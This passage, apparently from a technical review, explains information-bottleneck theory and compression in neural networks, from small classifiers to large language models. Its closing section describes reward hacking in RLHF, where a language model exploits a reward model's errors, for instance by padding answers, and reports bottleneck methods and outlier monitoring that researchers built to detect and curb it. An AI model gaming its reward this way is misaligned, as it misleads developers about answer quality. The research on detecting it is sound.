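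They suggest that at least part of the initial rise in the 2017 plots may come from sorting the outputs into bins. Small random starting weights give a binary layer a wide variety of patterns, so its entropy starts high. In an ordinary tanh network, the same weights produce outputs close to zero, which fall into only a few bins, so the estimated entropy starts low.

Nothnagel and Geiger then compared I(X;Z) at the end of training with accuracy on held-out data, across different starting weights and strengths of weight decay. A negative rank correlation means that the more compressed networks tended to be more accurate, and a positive one means that they tended to be less accurate. These are some of the results for the last hidden layer:

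| Dataset | Network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Layers of 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 neurons | −0.761 |
| MNIST | Hourglass, which narrows and then widens | 0.782 |
| FashionMNIST | Bottleneck, with a narrow layer near the end | 0.857 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard LeNet5, a small convolutional network | −0.642 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 with narrower final layers | 0.490 |

Of the 19 reported correlations, 12 are positive, all statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and seven are negative, four of them significant. Two of the positive correlations come from layers of the 12-bit networks that were too wide for reliable estimates. Overall, compressed representations went with lower accuracy somewhat more often than with higher accuracy, and the sign of the correlation could change between two networks trained on the same dataset.

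Their main explanation is underfitting. A representation can have low I(X;Z) because it has lost irrelevant details or information needed for the task. In the three-bit example from earlier, dropping B and C removes 2 bits without reducing accuracy, but then dropping A removes 1 more bit and reduces accuracy from 90 to 50 percent. The correlation between compression and accuracy therefore depends on which part of this range a set of networks covers. In one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy first rose and then fell as weight decay increased, so a different choice of settings could have reversed the sign of the correlation.

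Underfitting doesn't always mean more compression, though. In the digit networks with a correlation of −0.761, stronger weight decay lowered accuracy and raised I(X;Z). Nothnagel and Geiger call this surprising and leave it unexplained.

### Timing, correlation and cause

Watching networks train can refute a causal claim with a single counterexample, though establishing a cause is harder. If a network compresses without noisy gradients, noise is not necessary for compression, and if one generalizes well without compressing, compression is not necessary for generalization.

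The strongest evidence that noise causes compression was timing. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis reports that, across batch sizes, the start of compression varied roughly linearly with the point at which noise began to dominate the gradients. But Saxe and colleagues found the same change in the gradients in ReLU and linear networks that never compressed. Saturation could also explain the timing in tanh networks. As neurons saturate, their outputs crowd into the end bins, which lowers the estimate of I(X;Z), and the gradients passing back through them shrink.

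Correlations between compression and accuracy have a similar problem. Geiger describes several studies in which compression of the output layer correlated with better generalization. The output layer represents the network's confidence in each class. As that confidence grows, the outputs settle into fewer patterns, so their compression may only be a sign of successful learning.

Goldfeld and colleagues prevented compression with a penalty that also constrained the size and direction of the weights, and this constraint alone could have improved accuracy. Their experiment therefore shows that a network can do well without compressing, but not how much compression helps or hurts when everything else stays the same.

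## Observing large language models

The experiments so far used small networks on small tasks. A large language model has billions of weights and often sees its training text only once, so findings from the 12-bit task or handwritten digits may not apply to it.

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, each layer computes a vector (a list of up to several thousand numbers) from that token and, in most current models, the tokens before it. X is therefore the text up to a given token, Y is the text that follows, and Z is the vectors computed for that token.

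In *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), Conklin, Hosking and colleagues argue that training a language model is a form of lossy compression. In their account, the model first gains information about the text and then discards what doesn't help it predict the next words, much like the two phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017. Conklin and colleagues tested this on copies of a model saved at different points in training (checkpoints) and on dozens of finished models.

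### The soft-entropy estimator

Binning is impractical at this scale. For a model with 64 layers of 5,120 numbers each, sorting a single passage of 512 tokens into 50 bins per number would take about 8.4 billion values. Nearly every vector would also get its own combination of bins. Conklin and colleagues instead used the soft-entropy estimator, which comes from a doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025). For each layer, it works as follows:

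1. Scale every token's vector to length 1, so that it becomes a point on a sphere and only its direction matters.
2. Choose 100 reference points at random on the same sphere.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each vector and each reference point, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. Convert each vector's 100 similarities into 100 weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the nearest reference points.
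5. Average these weights over all the tokens in the sample and calculate the entropy of the result.
6. Repeat step 5 for each label separately, for example using only the occurrences of "cat", and average these entropies according to how common each label is.

The estimated mutual information between the labels and the vectors is the entropy from step 5 minus the average from step 6. Conklin and colleagues divide this estimate by the logarithm of 100, the highest possible entropy, and average the result over the layers.

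For example, suppose there are four reference points and two equally common tokens. One token's vectors are spread evenly over the first two points and the other's over the last two. The overall entropy is 2 bits and the entropy for each token is 1 bit, so the estimate is the difference, 1 bit. If training spreads both tokens' vectors evenly over the first two points, the overall entropy also becomes 1 bit and the estimate falls to zero, even if every vector is still distinct.

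The estimator therefore measures geometric compression. It uses only the directions of the vectors, so its estimate changes when those directions cluster or overlap, but not when a whole layer shrinks. As in smaller networks without noise, the exact mutual information probably hardly changes during training.

The sharpness of step 4 also matters, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are all nearly at right angles. Conklin and colleagues divide the similarities by a temperature of roughly 1/√(2d ln 100), where d is the number of dimensions, before converting them to weights. For 5,120 dimensions the temperature is about 0.0046, so a difference of 0.01 in similarity changes a weight almost ninefold.

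Conklin tested the estimator on samples from normal distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions, whose entropy is known exactly. The errors were small, although a much slower method based on clustering was slightly more accurate in high dimensions. The test is limited because large models have far more dimensions and a single normal distribution has no separate clusters. Conklin and colleagues use the same 10,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web text, for every model so that the estimates are comparable, but they do not claim to recover the true entropy.

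### Using n-grams to represent context

Most long passages occur only once, so there are no repeated contexts to average over. Conklin and colleagues therefore label each vector with only an n-gram, the last one to four tokens of its context. In "the dog chased the cat up the tree", the vector at "cat" has the token label "cat", the bigram label "the cat" and the trigram label "chased the cat". The corresponding labels for Y are "up", "up the" and "up the tree". The vector still depends on the whole passage up to and including "cat".

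They call I(X;Z) complexity and I(Z;Y) expressivity. They define "optimality" as the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z) and interpret it as closeness to the best possible compression, with 1 as the ideal.

### Compression during training

The main training results come from OLMo2, a family of open models with published checkpoints. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about both the current and the next token increased at first. Then, as the model's loss began to level off, information about the current token fell while information about the next token held steady. The same two phases appeared with 50 reference points instead of 100, and with two other text datasets.

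Conklin and colleagues used trigrams to compare model sizes. The models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters both expanded and then moved toward a ratio of 1. The model with 1 billion parameters also expanded, but then fluctuated and slowly drifted away from that ratio.

With trigrams and quadgrams, the larger models' estimated information about the following text also fell. A network approaching a minimal sufficient representation should keep that information. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the text before and after a given point is so similar in kind that a model can't easily compress one without the other. But the 7-billion-parameter model's loss was still falling slowly, so its next-token predictions were not getting worse. The estimator may be missing some of the information the model uses to predict.

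They also suggest that a model needs a minimum size to compress data of a given complexity. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, fits this idea because it behaved much like the smallest OLMo2 model. The Pythia models fit it less well. The 1.4-billion-parameter model went through both phases, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training.

Conklin and colleagues attribute this to Pythia's much smaller training set, which has about 300 billion tokens. That is about 43 tokens per parameter for the larger Pythia model and 214 for the smaller one, compared with 4,000 for the smallest OLMo2 model. Compression may therefore require enough data for the model's size but not too much, though this is a guess from only a few training runs.

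Conklin had earlier used the estimator to follow five training runs of BERT, an older model that learns to fill in missing words. The overall entropy of its representations showed no general decline over 2 million training steps. Early on, the vectors for different tokens moved to separate regions of the space. These regions later overlapped more, as each token's vectors came to depend more on context. Conklin suggests that BERT may not have trained long enough to compress.

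### Is the bound really the bound?

Conklin and colleagues conclude that these models approach the information bottleneck bound, the best possible trade-off between complexity and expressivity. But they draw this bound as the line I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y), on which every bit a representation holds about the input is also a bit about the output. They acknowledge that this line is generally looser than the true bound, which they couldn't calculate for natural language. They did calculate it for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, to find where it levels off, and assumed a straight line up to that point.

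Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that the straight line is correct when the input determines the label, but the preceding words in a text rarely determine the next one. In the earlier three-bit example, where 10 percent of labels are flipped, no representation can have a ratio above 0.64, and the minimal sufficient representation, A alone, has a ratio of 0.531. A model could therefore be optimal and still be far from the line.

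The ratio is also higher for representations that keep very little information. In the same example, it gets close to 0.64 only when the representation is almost pure noise, so a nearly useless code scores higher than the minimal sufficient one. This could matter for real models because their estimated complexity is low. Among the finished models, the highest token-level complexity was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1 bit per layer.

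Another problem is that the line is a limit only if Z depends on X alone. That is true when X is the whole context, but not when X is only the current token, because Z also depends on earlier words. Suppose a text alternates between two words chosen at random, as in "lamp river lamp river". A representation that kept only the previous word would predict the next word perfectly and contain no information about the current one, so its ratio would be infinite. Real text is less extreme, but a ratio of 1 is still not a limit at the token level.

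Longer n-grams reduce this problem but introduce another. Conklin and colleagues found that ratios were closer to 1 with longer n-grams, and concluded that models compress contextual information more optimally. But if every n-gram in the sample occurred only once, each label would pick out a single vector, whether the label came from the preceding or the following text. The two estimates would then be equal, so even an untrained network would have a ratio of 1.

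Rare n-grams can't explain everything, since the ratios also changed during training on a fixed sample. Conklin and colleagues say that their estimates for up to three tokens are reliable, but that those for four are noisy enough that some models appear to cross the bound. Their results are good evidence that the representations in some large models spread out and then become more compressed geometrically, but not that this compression is optimal.

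### Compression and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The table shows how four measures correlated with the models' combined scores. The first three measures use token labels.

| Measure | Rank correlation with combined score |
|---|---|
| Complexity, I(X;Z) | −0.38 |
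| Expressivity, I(Z;Y) | 0.08 |
| Ratio, I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z) | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Better models therefore tended to have less information about the current token and a higher ratio. A measurement on ordinary web text surprisingly correlates with scores on mathematics and science questions, but the correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about 27 percent of the variance in the models' ranks. The ratio had almost no correlation (0.07) with scores on the instruction-following benchmark.

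Preference information is the estimated mutual information between a model's representations and a label for whether people preferred or rejected a response. It correlated most strongly with the combined score. But the preferred responses in this dataset were often more correct, so the measure may partly reflect whether a model can distinguish good answers from bad ones, which is close to what the benchmarks test.

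The kind of information a model keeps also matters. In better models, a larger share of the information was about the few tokens before the current one, and a smaller share was about the current token alone. This fits the idea of keeping relevant information, but it doesn't show that less information is better overall.

Larger models usually score higher, so model size might explain some of these correlations. Conklin and colleagues also calculated partial correlations that hold the number of parameters fixed, but they base their discussion on the plain ones. Even a strong partial correlation could be due to other differences between the models, such as the amount and quality of their training data. Models from the same family share much of their design and data, so these 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent ones would.

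They propose using the ratio to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, but have not yet tested this.

### Differences between layers

Other studies compare the layers within a trained model. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) measured prompt entropy, which is higher when the vectors for a prompt's tokens are more varied. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, layers with lower entropy tended to do better on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects (a correlation of −0.43, excluding the earliest layers). But neighboring layers are similar, and many other properties change with depth, so this is weak evidence that low entropy helps.

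*Layer by Layer* (2025) tested representations from three small language models on tasks such as classifying texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, with average improvements of 2 to 16 percent. The paper attributes this to intermediate layers discarding low-level noise without compressing too much. Alternatively, the last layer may specialize in predicting tokens and lose information that other tasks need. The two explanations are compatible, because how much compression is too much depends on the task.

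### Human categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared how language models and people group concepts. They used three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, such as how typical a robin is of birds. They clustered the vectors for the same items from more than 40 language models.

The clusters matched the human categories much better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models' best layers averaged about 0.55. But the models did not capture typicality well. For most of them, the similarity between an item's vector and its category's vector correlated with people's typicality ratings at below 0.2.

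Shani and colleagues scored each way of grouping the items by

I(X;C) + β × distortion,

where C is an item's group and distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the center of its group. Here a larger β favors detail over compression, and they set it to 1. With 48 items in eight equal groups, for example, the first term is 3 bits. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that are richer in meaning.

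The design of the comparison favors the models. Their clusters came from k-means, which searches for groups with small squared distances to their centers, and the distortion term measures those same distances. Scoring the human categories also requires vectors, but people did not choose their categories to be compact in that space. The human categories would therefore probably have scored worse even if they were ideal for human purposes.

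Research on color names supports the opposite conclusion about people. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* cites converging evidence that human categories are close to optimal under the information bottleneck. The two findings need not conflict, because relevance in the color studies means how well a word conveys a color to a listener, while Shani and colleagues base it on distances between vectors.

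Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between their compression score and accuracy on MMLU (−0.20). This result is compatible with the correlation of 0.52 that Conklin and colleagues found, since the two measures have little in common, but it shows that the link between compression and performance depends on the measure.

They also followed 57 checkpoints of an earlier OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. Its clusters came to resemble human categories within about the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. After that, the match improved only gradually, while the layer with the best match moved from the 29th to the 23rd. This loose two-phase pattern differs from the fitting and compression phases of the 2017 theory.

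### Lossless compression of text

Language models are also very good at lossless compression, which recovers the original text exactly. The code described earlier, which uses about log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome with probability p, works here because the receiver can run the same model on the tokens decoded so far. The compressed file's size is therefore essentially the model's total log loss on the text.

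*Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) reports that methods based on language models compress Wikipedia text to about 0.85 bits per byte, compared with 2.58 for gzip. On a different collection of text, Llama 3.1 405B needs 0.54 bits per byte. The paper also cites Delétang and colleagues (2023), who found that language models can compress images and speech too, though less well.

These figures exclude the model, which the receiver also needs. At 16 bits per parameter, the Llama model takes up about 810 gigabytes. At 0.54 bits per byte, the compressed file and the model together would be smaller than the original only if the original were larger than about 870 gigabytes.

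A model that gives good lossless compression must predict well, but its representations need not be compressed. In the three-bit example, a predictor that keeps all three bits and one that keeps only A compress Y equally well.

It doesn't show how much information the weights contain either. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) points out that two networks can reach the same loss, one by memorizing its training data and the other by finding a general solution that takes up fewer of its weights. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay about the 2026 paper, describes training as squeezing tens of terabytes of text into gigabytes of weights. That paper's experiments measure the vectors a model computes while reading, so they can't show how much of the training text its weights retain.

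## Experiments that change the amount of compression

The language models in the previous section differed in size, data and design as well as in how much they compressed, so correlations among them can't isolate the effect of compression. Experiments can instead change the amount of compression directly. Some researchers add a penalty on information to an otherwise unchanged training objective. Others build networks that can't lose information, or reward networks for keeping their clusters loose.

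### The variational information bottleneck

The bottleneck objective contains two quantities, I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y), that nobody can compute for photographs. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced each with a bound that a network can calculate during training.

The encoder is noisy because I(X;Z) would otherwise be infinite or constant. For each image x, it outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every number in the representation. It computes z = μ(x) + σ(x)ε, where ε is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. Since ε doesn't depend on the weights, ordinary gradient methods can adjust both μ and σ.

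For I(Z;Y), they used the lower bound from the section on measurement, which is H(Y) minus the log loss of a decoder q(y|z) that predicts the label from z. H(Y) depends only on the data, so lowering the loss raises the bound.

For I(X;Z), they used the variational upper bound from the same section. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of p(z|x), the distribution of codes for one image, from a fixed standard normal distribution r(z), which stands in for the distribution of codes for all images together. Together, the two bounds give a loss to minimize:

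average of [−log q(y|z) + β KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))].

Here β multiplies the compression term, so a larger β means more compression.

For a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) in natural units. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is zero and the number conveys nothing about the image. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence is about 5.5 bits, which is worthwhile only if it lowers the log loss by more than β times that amount.

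Alemi and colleagues first tried a range of β on handwritten digits (MNIST). A network without the penalty got 1.38 percent of the test images wrong, and dropout reduced this only to 1.34 percent. With the penalty at β = 0.001, the error was 1.13 percent, which is 25 fewer mistakes per 10,000 images than without it. At much smaller values of β, the encoder shrank its noise almost to zero and the network overfitted. Above about 0.01, the error rose sharply because the representation no longer held the 3.32 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. Alemi and colleagues did not present these figures as a record at the time.

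The best results came at values of β for which the upper bound on I(X;Z) was between about 10 and 100 bits. That is 3 to 30 times the size of a minimal sufficient representation, so the experiment supports some compression over none, but not minimality. The error also rose at values of β below 1, where the exact objective should preserve all the label information if the image determines the label. The penalty is only an upper bound, though, and a single bell-shaped r(z) fits ten separate clusters badly, so each useful bit was probably penalized far more than it should have been.

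One experiment trained small networks on features that an existing classifier extracted from ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 78.75 percent without a bottleneck, 78.87 percent with a noisy encoder and β = 0, and 80.12 percent with β = 0.01. Raising β from 0 to 0.01 reduced the amount of information from over 10,000 bits per image to about 45. The original classifier's last layer was slightly more accurate, at 80.4 percent.

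These networks differed mainly in their objective, so the penalty itself probably caused the improvement, a conclusion that observing ordinary training could not support. But the penalty lowers I(X;Z), keeps the noise from vanishing and pulls the means toward zero, and any of these might reduce overfitting. The comparison with β = 0 doesn't show which effect is responsible, because the network can then remove the noise.

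### Penalizing only superfluous information

Even a representation that records the digit and nothing else costs at least 3.32 bits under this penalty. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed charging only for superfluous information, by minimizing

I(X;Z|Y) − γ I(Z;Y).

Since Z comes from X alone, I(X;Z|Y) equals I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y). Substituting this turns the objective into I(X;Z) − (γ + 1) I(Z;Y), which is the original information bottleneck with β = γ + 1 on the prediction term. The two objectives therefore have the same ideal solutions, but Fischer improves the approximation by replacing the single distribution r(z) with a learned distribution for each class, b(z|y). A perfectly compressed representation of the label then incurs no penalty, and any remaining penalty is an upper limit on the number of superfluous bits.

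Fischer sets the strength of compression through ρ = ln γ, where a lower ρ means more compression. If the input determines the label, a sufficiently powerful network at ρ = 0 should keep all the label information and nothing else. With noisy labels, the same setting can compress too much. In the three-bit example, ρ = 0 corresponds to β = 2, where a corrupted copy of A scores better than A.

Fischer and Alemi (2020) describe a simple version in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*. They add noise with a variance of 1 to the last hidden layer and learn a center for each class. The penalty is, on average, half the squared distance between an image's representation and the center of its class, multiplied by e^(−ρ). In this design, removing superfluous information is the same operation as tightening each class's cluster. They switch the noise off after training, so the limit on information no longer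 applies to the finished classifier.

Fischer trained 60 networks on pictures of clothing, changing only the objective and ρ. At ρ = 0, the measured information settled at 3.32 bits, the size of a minimal sufficient representation for ten equally common classes, and accuracy stayed high. At ρ = −1, accuracy fell sharply. On CIFAR-10, his best network at ρ = 0 reached 97.51 percent, compared with 97.06 percent at ρ = 5. The gap was larger on a newer set of test photographs, where the scores were 93.6 and 91.9 percent. This is better evidence for minimality than the digit experiment, though it rests on the best of three networks at each setting.

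In another test, he gave every training image a fixed random label. Ordinary networks began to memorize the labels after about 40 epochs, while bottleneck networks with ρ below 6 had learned nothing after 100. Fischer considers this the desired behavior, because the labels contain no information about images in general. But the objective can't fully explain the result, because each training image determines its label once the random labels are fixed. A network that memorized all the labels and kept nothing else would therefore score perfectly at ρ = 0, as the encoder with the stored photographs did earlier. More likely, memorizing starts slowly, and the penalty for keeping information outweighs the small early gains in prediction.

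Some of Fischer's results favor keeping more information. He used the number of bits a model used to encode an image to detect unfamiliar inputs, such as digits shown to a clothing classifier. A variational bottleneck at ρ = 4, which kept well over 3.32 bits, separated familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly in all four tests. The conditional bottleneck at ρ = 0 did slightly worse in three of them. Fischer concludes that excess information may do no harm in this task, but that losing label information does.

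Networks were also hard to train under strong compression. Of the 25 networks Fischer and Alemi trained on CIFAR-10, only those with ρ of at least 1 learned anything. Fischer and Alemi attribute this to a lack of capacity, and they had the same trouble on ImageNet with ResNet50, a standard residual network. With weaker compression, the bottleneck reduced ResNet50's ImageNet error from 24.0 to 22.8 percent when they trained it without extra data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images).

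### Were the bottleneck networks robust?

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly to make a network misclassify it. Most attacks use the gradient to find the small pixel changes that raise the network's loss fastest. Alemi and colleagues suggested that many such changes would not affect a compressed representation. They tested attacks meant to make a network label each of 30 photographs as a soccer ball. The attacks failed on 13 photographs with their ImageNet network, but succeeded every time with ordinary networks. In those 13 cases, the attack still made their network choose some other wrong label.

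Fischer and Alemi later compared their CIFAR-10 bottleneck networks with a network that other researchers had trained on attacked images, a standard defense. The attacks used in that training limited the change to each pixel, and the training had lowered the network's accuracy on normal photographs from 95.5 to 87.3 percent. Many of the bottleneck networks were more accurate than the defended network under this kind of attack, although they had not been trained on attacked images, and they scored at least 93.9 percent on normal photographs. Under an attack that limits the total change to the image instead, the defended network scored 45.7 percent, an undefended network 66 percent, and the bottleneck networks over 80 percent. On ImageNet, a deeper network's accuracy under attack rose from 0.09 to about 17 percent.

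In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) found that earlier tests had overstated this robustness because their attacks were weak. The problem is gradient obfuscation, where the loss around an image is so flat or irregular that its gradient doesn't lead to the changes that would fool the network. The attack then fails even though such changes exist.

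Some attacks could change each pixel by half of its full range, which is enough to turn every image solid gray. Under such an attack, no classifier of ten digits should get more than about 10 percent right. The bottleneck networks scored higher, which meant that the attack was failing to find changes that would fool them. When Korshunova and colleagues ran a stronger attack from many random starting points, with a smaller limit on pixel changes, accuracy on digits fell to zero.

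On CIFAR-10, the usual attack gave implausible results even without a bottleneck, with some undefended networks scoring higher than a network trained on attacked images. A combination of stronger attacks reduced the undefended networks' accuracy to zero. The accuracy of the conditional bottleneck networks varied greatly with the random starting point, and the best kept 15.8 percent. Korshunova and colleagues concluded that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defense, and left open whether they reliably help.

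Fischer had anticipated the objection and attacked his network with images designed to fool other networks, which doesn't require his network's gradients. These attacks did less damage than direct ones. This is reassuring but not decisive, because an image that fools one network often fails to fool another. Korshunova and colleagues trained networks of a different design, so they didn't directly test Fischer's.

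They also built a small problem where the right answer is obvious. The sign of one feature always gives the label, and flipping it usually takes a large change. The sign of another feature matches the label 90 percent of the time, and a small change can flip it. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the reliable sign, which takes 1 bit. The trained bottleneck used both features, so an attacker could cause errors by shifting the less reliable one. The failure may come from the approximation or the training rather than the principle, but engineers can only use the approximation.

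Fischer and Alemi also tested their ImageNet networks on images with blur, snow, digital noise and other ordinary damage. This damage doesn't depend on gradients, so the criticism doesn't apply to these results. For ResNet50 without extra augmentation, the bottleneck reduced the error on images with added Gaussian noise from 71.3 to 65.4 percent. They had chosen ρ for its accuracy on undamaged images, not for this test.

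### Networks that cannot discard information

To test whether good classification requires hidden layers to lose information, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built *i-RevNet*, a network whose hidden layers can't lose any. Each block divides its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs b and a + F(b), where F is a small network. Because b is in the output, one can compute F(b) again and subtract it to recover a, even if F itself isn't reversible. For example, if a = 3, b = 5 and F(5) = 7, the block outputs 5 and 10, and 10 − 7 gives back the 3. Ordinary image networks also discard detail by shrinking the image between layers. i-RevNet instead rearranges neighboring pixels into extra channels, which keeps every value.

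The network loses information only at the end, where it averages over positions in the image and computes the class scores. The table compares two versions of it with standard networks on ImageNet.

| Network | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, a standard residual network | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet, partly reversible | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, larger version | 181 million | 24.7% |
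| i-RevNet, smaller version | 29 million | 26.7% |

The network that kept all the information in its input was about 2 percentage points less accurate than the ResNet at a similar size, and it matched the ResNet when it had about seven times as many parameters. Jacobsen and colleagues had tried few settings and expected to narrow the gap.

The i-RevNet classifies well even though its design prevents the hidden layers from losing information, so compression in those layers can't be necessary for good classification. This conclusion doesn't depend on an estimator, which might miss compression in a trained network. Almost any network without noise preserves information in theory, as the section on measurement explained, but often only in remote decimal places. The i-RevNet, however, has an explicit inverse that works on a real computer without serious rounding errors. In its later layers, images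 of the same class still moved closer together, and the classes became easier to separate with a linear classifier. Geometric compression can therefore help classification without any loss of information.

In *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) removed layers that seemed to do little besides geometric compression. During training, they measured the spread within classes divided by the spread between classes, and compared each layer's ratio with its value after the first epoch. Once the pattern had been stable for 15 epochs, they cut off the late layers in which the ratio had fallen, attached a simple classifier and continued training. The smaller networks were about as accurate as the full ones. The removed layers' compression was therefore mostly redundant, although the new classifier still had to reduce the representation to a label.

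### Clustering, flatness and delayed generalization

Neural collapse, the extreme form of clustering, often appears in networks that generalize well. So does flatness, which means that small changes to the weights barely change the training loss. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, used grokking to try to separate the two. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and begins to do well on new ones only much later, sometimes after hundreds of thousands of further steps. This delay lets researchers see which property appears with generalization and which appears before it.

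In one experiment, a small transformer was trained on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. The clusters began to tighten while the network was still only memorizing, but flatness stayed poor until about when accuracy on new examples began to rise, and then improved sharply.

The researchers also intervened in training, because timing alone can't establish a cause. While training a residual network on CIFAR-10, they rewarded it for having loose, poorly separated clusters. The clusters loosened throughout most of training, but accuracy on new photographs and flatness hardly changed. In another experiment, they rewarded the network for poor flatness. Accuracy stayed near 60 percent, compared with about 78 percent under normal training, and recovered when they removed the reward partway through.

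The result on clustering is convincing, because a single network that generalizes without neural collapse is enough to show that collapse isn't necessary. The result on flatness is weaker than the paper's title suggests. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, networks pushed away from flatness still reached 38 percent accuracy, compared with 43 percent normally. Han and colleagues note that the reward they used to push networks away from flatness works only while the network is uncertain about its predictions, which conflicts with learning to classify. The reward may therefore have lowered accuracy partly by keeping the network unsure. They add that training for extra flatness brings little improvement.

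Han and colleagues also explain why neural collapse and flatness usually appear together. Under neural collapse, all training images of a class share one representation, and the last layer's weights point toward the class centers. Training can then keep lowering the loss by making those weights larger, which brings every prediction closer to certainty. Han and colleagues prove that their measure of sharpness shrinks exponentially as the weights grow. Collapse can therefore produce flatness, though a network can also become flat in other ways.

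### Low information without tight clusters

These results on clustering don't show what happened to mutual information. Adilova and colleagues measured both in their 2026 study, which covers about 500 networks, eight architectures and five datasets of images and text. Tight clusters and low mutual information went together in the noisy networks of Goldfeld and colleagues, where the amount of noise was fixed. If the noise can change too, the two need not occur together.

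Suppose that the codes for one class are normally distributed along a single dimension, before the network adds normally distributed noise. The superfluous information is ½ log₂(1 + spread/noise), where both quantities are variances:

| Spread of the codes | Noise | Total spread of the class | Superfluous bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
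| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 3.33 |

If the class centers stay where they are, the loosest cluster has the least information and the tightest has the most.

Some of the networks used the conditional entropy bottleneck with noise that the network could adjust. For these, Adilova and colleagues varied β, which in their version multiplies the prediction loss, so a larger β means less compression. The other networks used Gaussian dropout, with an extra term that encouraged or discouraged clustering. Dropout noise is proportional to a neuron's output and vanishes where the output is zero, which could make I(X;Z) infinite. Adilova and colleagues therefore first extended their earlier proof for ReLU, showing that I(X;Z) is also finite for smooth activation functions such as tanh, because these approach zero too gradually to make it infinite.

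In both groups, networks with more information tended to have tighter clusters. The rank correlation between information and looseness was −0.83 on test data for the bottleneck networks and −0.46 on training data for the dropout networks. But the sign was not stable. The correlation was −0.54 in a set of dropout networks that underfitted, 0.27 in a set that fitted normally and 0.37 in a set that overfitted.

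Adilova and colleagues suspect that generalization is a confounder that affects both quantities and so creates a correlation between them. In the bottleneck networks, too much compression leaves the network underfitted, with noisy, scattered codes that contain little information. Relaxing the compression lets the network learn the classes, which tightens the clusters and adds information. Accuracy rose along with β for the same reason. Adilova and colleagues leave a proper causal test to future work.

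Changing β in a bottleneck experiment affects how much information the representation keeps, the noise, the clusters and how well the network fits its data. A gain in accuracy therefore shows that changing β helped, but not which of these effects was responsible.

### Bottlenecks in reward models

Chatbot developers have a practical reason to want a model that ignores irrelevant details. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In reward hacking, the language model exploits the reward model's mistakes, for example by padding its answers, so its scores rise while the answers get no better or even get worse.

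*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the variational bottleneck to the reward model. An encoder built from a language model turns each answer into a noisy code, and a small network scores the code. Training raises the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's and penalizes the information in both codes. Miao and colleagues write their objective in terms of superfluous information, as Fischer does, but the penalty they use compares every code with the same fixed normal distribution, so it also penalizes information about the preference.

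In a simulated test of InfoRM, a model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human judges. It ranked 20,000 pairs of answers, and reward models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters learned from its rankings. In one version, 25 percent of the rankings were deliberately reversed. The test compared InfoRM with a standard reward model, a standard reward model plus a penalty for straying from the original language model, and an ensemble of reward models.

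When the language model was trained against the standard reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, the reward model's score kept climbing while the simulated judge's score eventually fell. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, with or without the reversed rankings. The simulation tests resistance to random errors better than to systematic ones, because any bias in the simulated judge counted as a true preference.

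Miao and colleagues also noticed that hacked answers had codes far from those of answers written before reinforcement learning. In a follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) examined this pattern in four language models and 15 datasets, using GPT-4 to identify the hacked answers. They added a penalty on the distance between a new answer's code and the usual ones. They also proposed monitoring the share of answers whose codes are at a distance that fewer than 1 in 100 normal answers would reach. With GPT-4 as the judge, InfoRM beat a standard reward model, and the new penalty improved it further. However, the penalty cannot separate hacked answers from those that are unusual because they are unusually good.

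A bottleneck discards information that doesn't predict the preference label, but information that people would call irrelevant can still predict it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer answers are over-represented among preferred answers in human data. Length therefore helps predict the label, so a sufficient representation may have to keep it, just as it had to keep the grass when every cow stood on grass.

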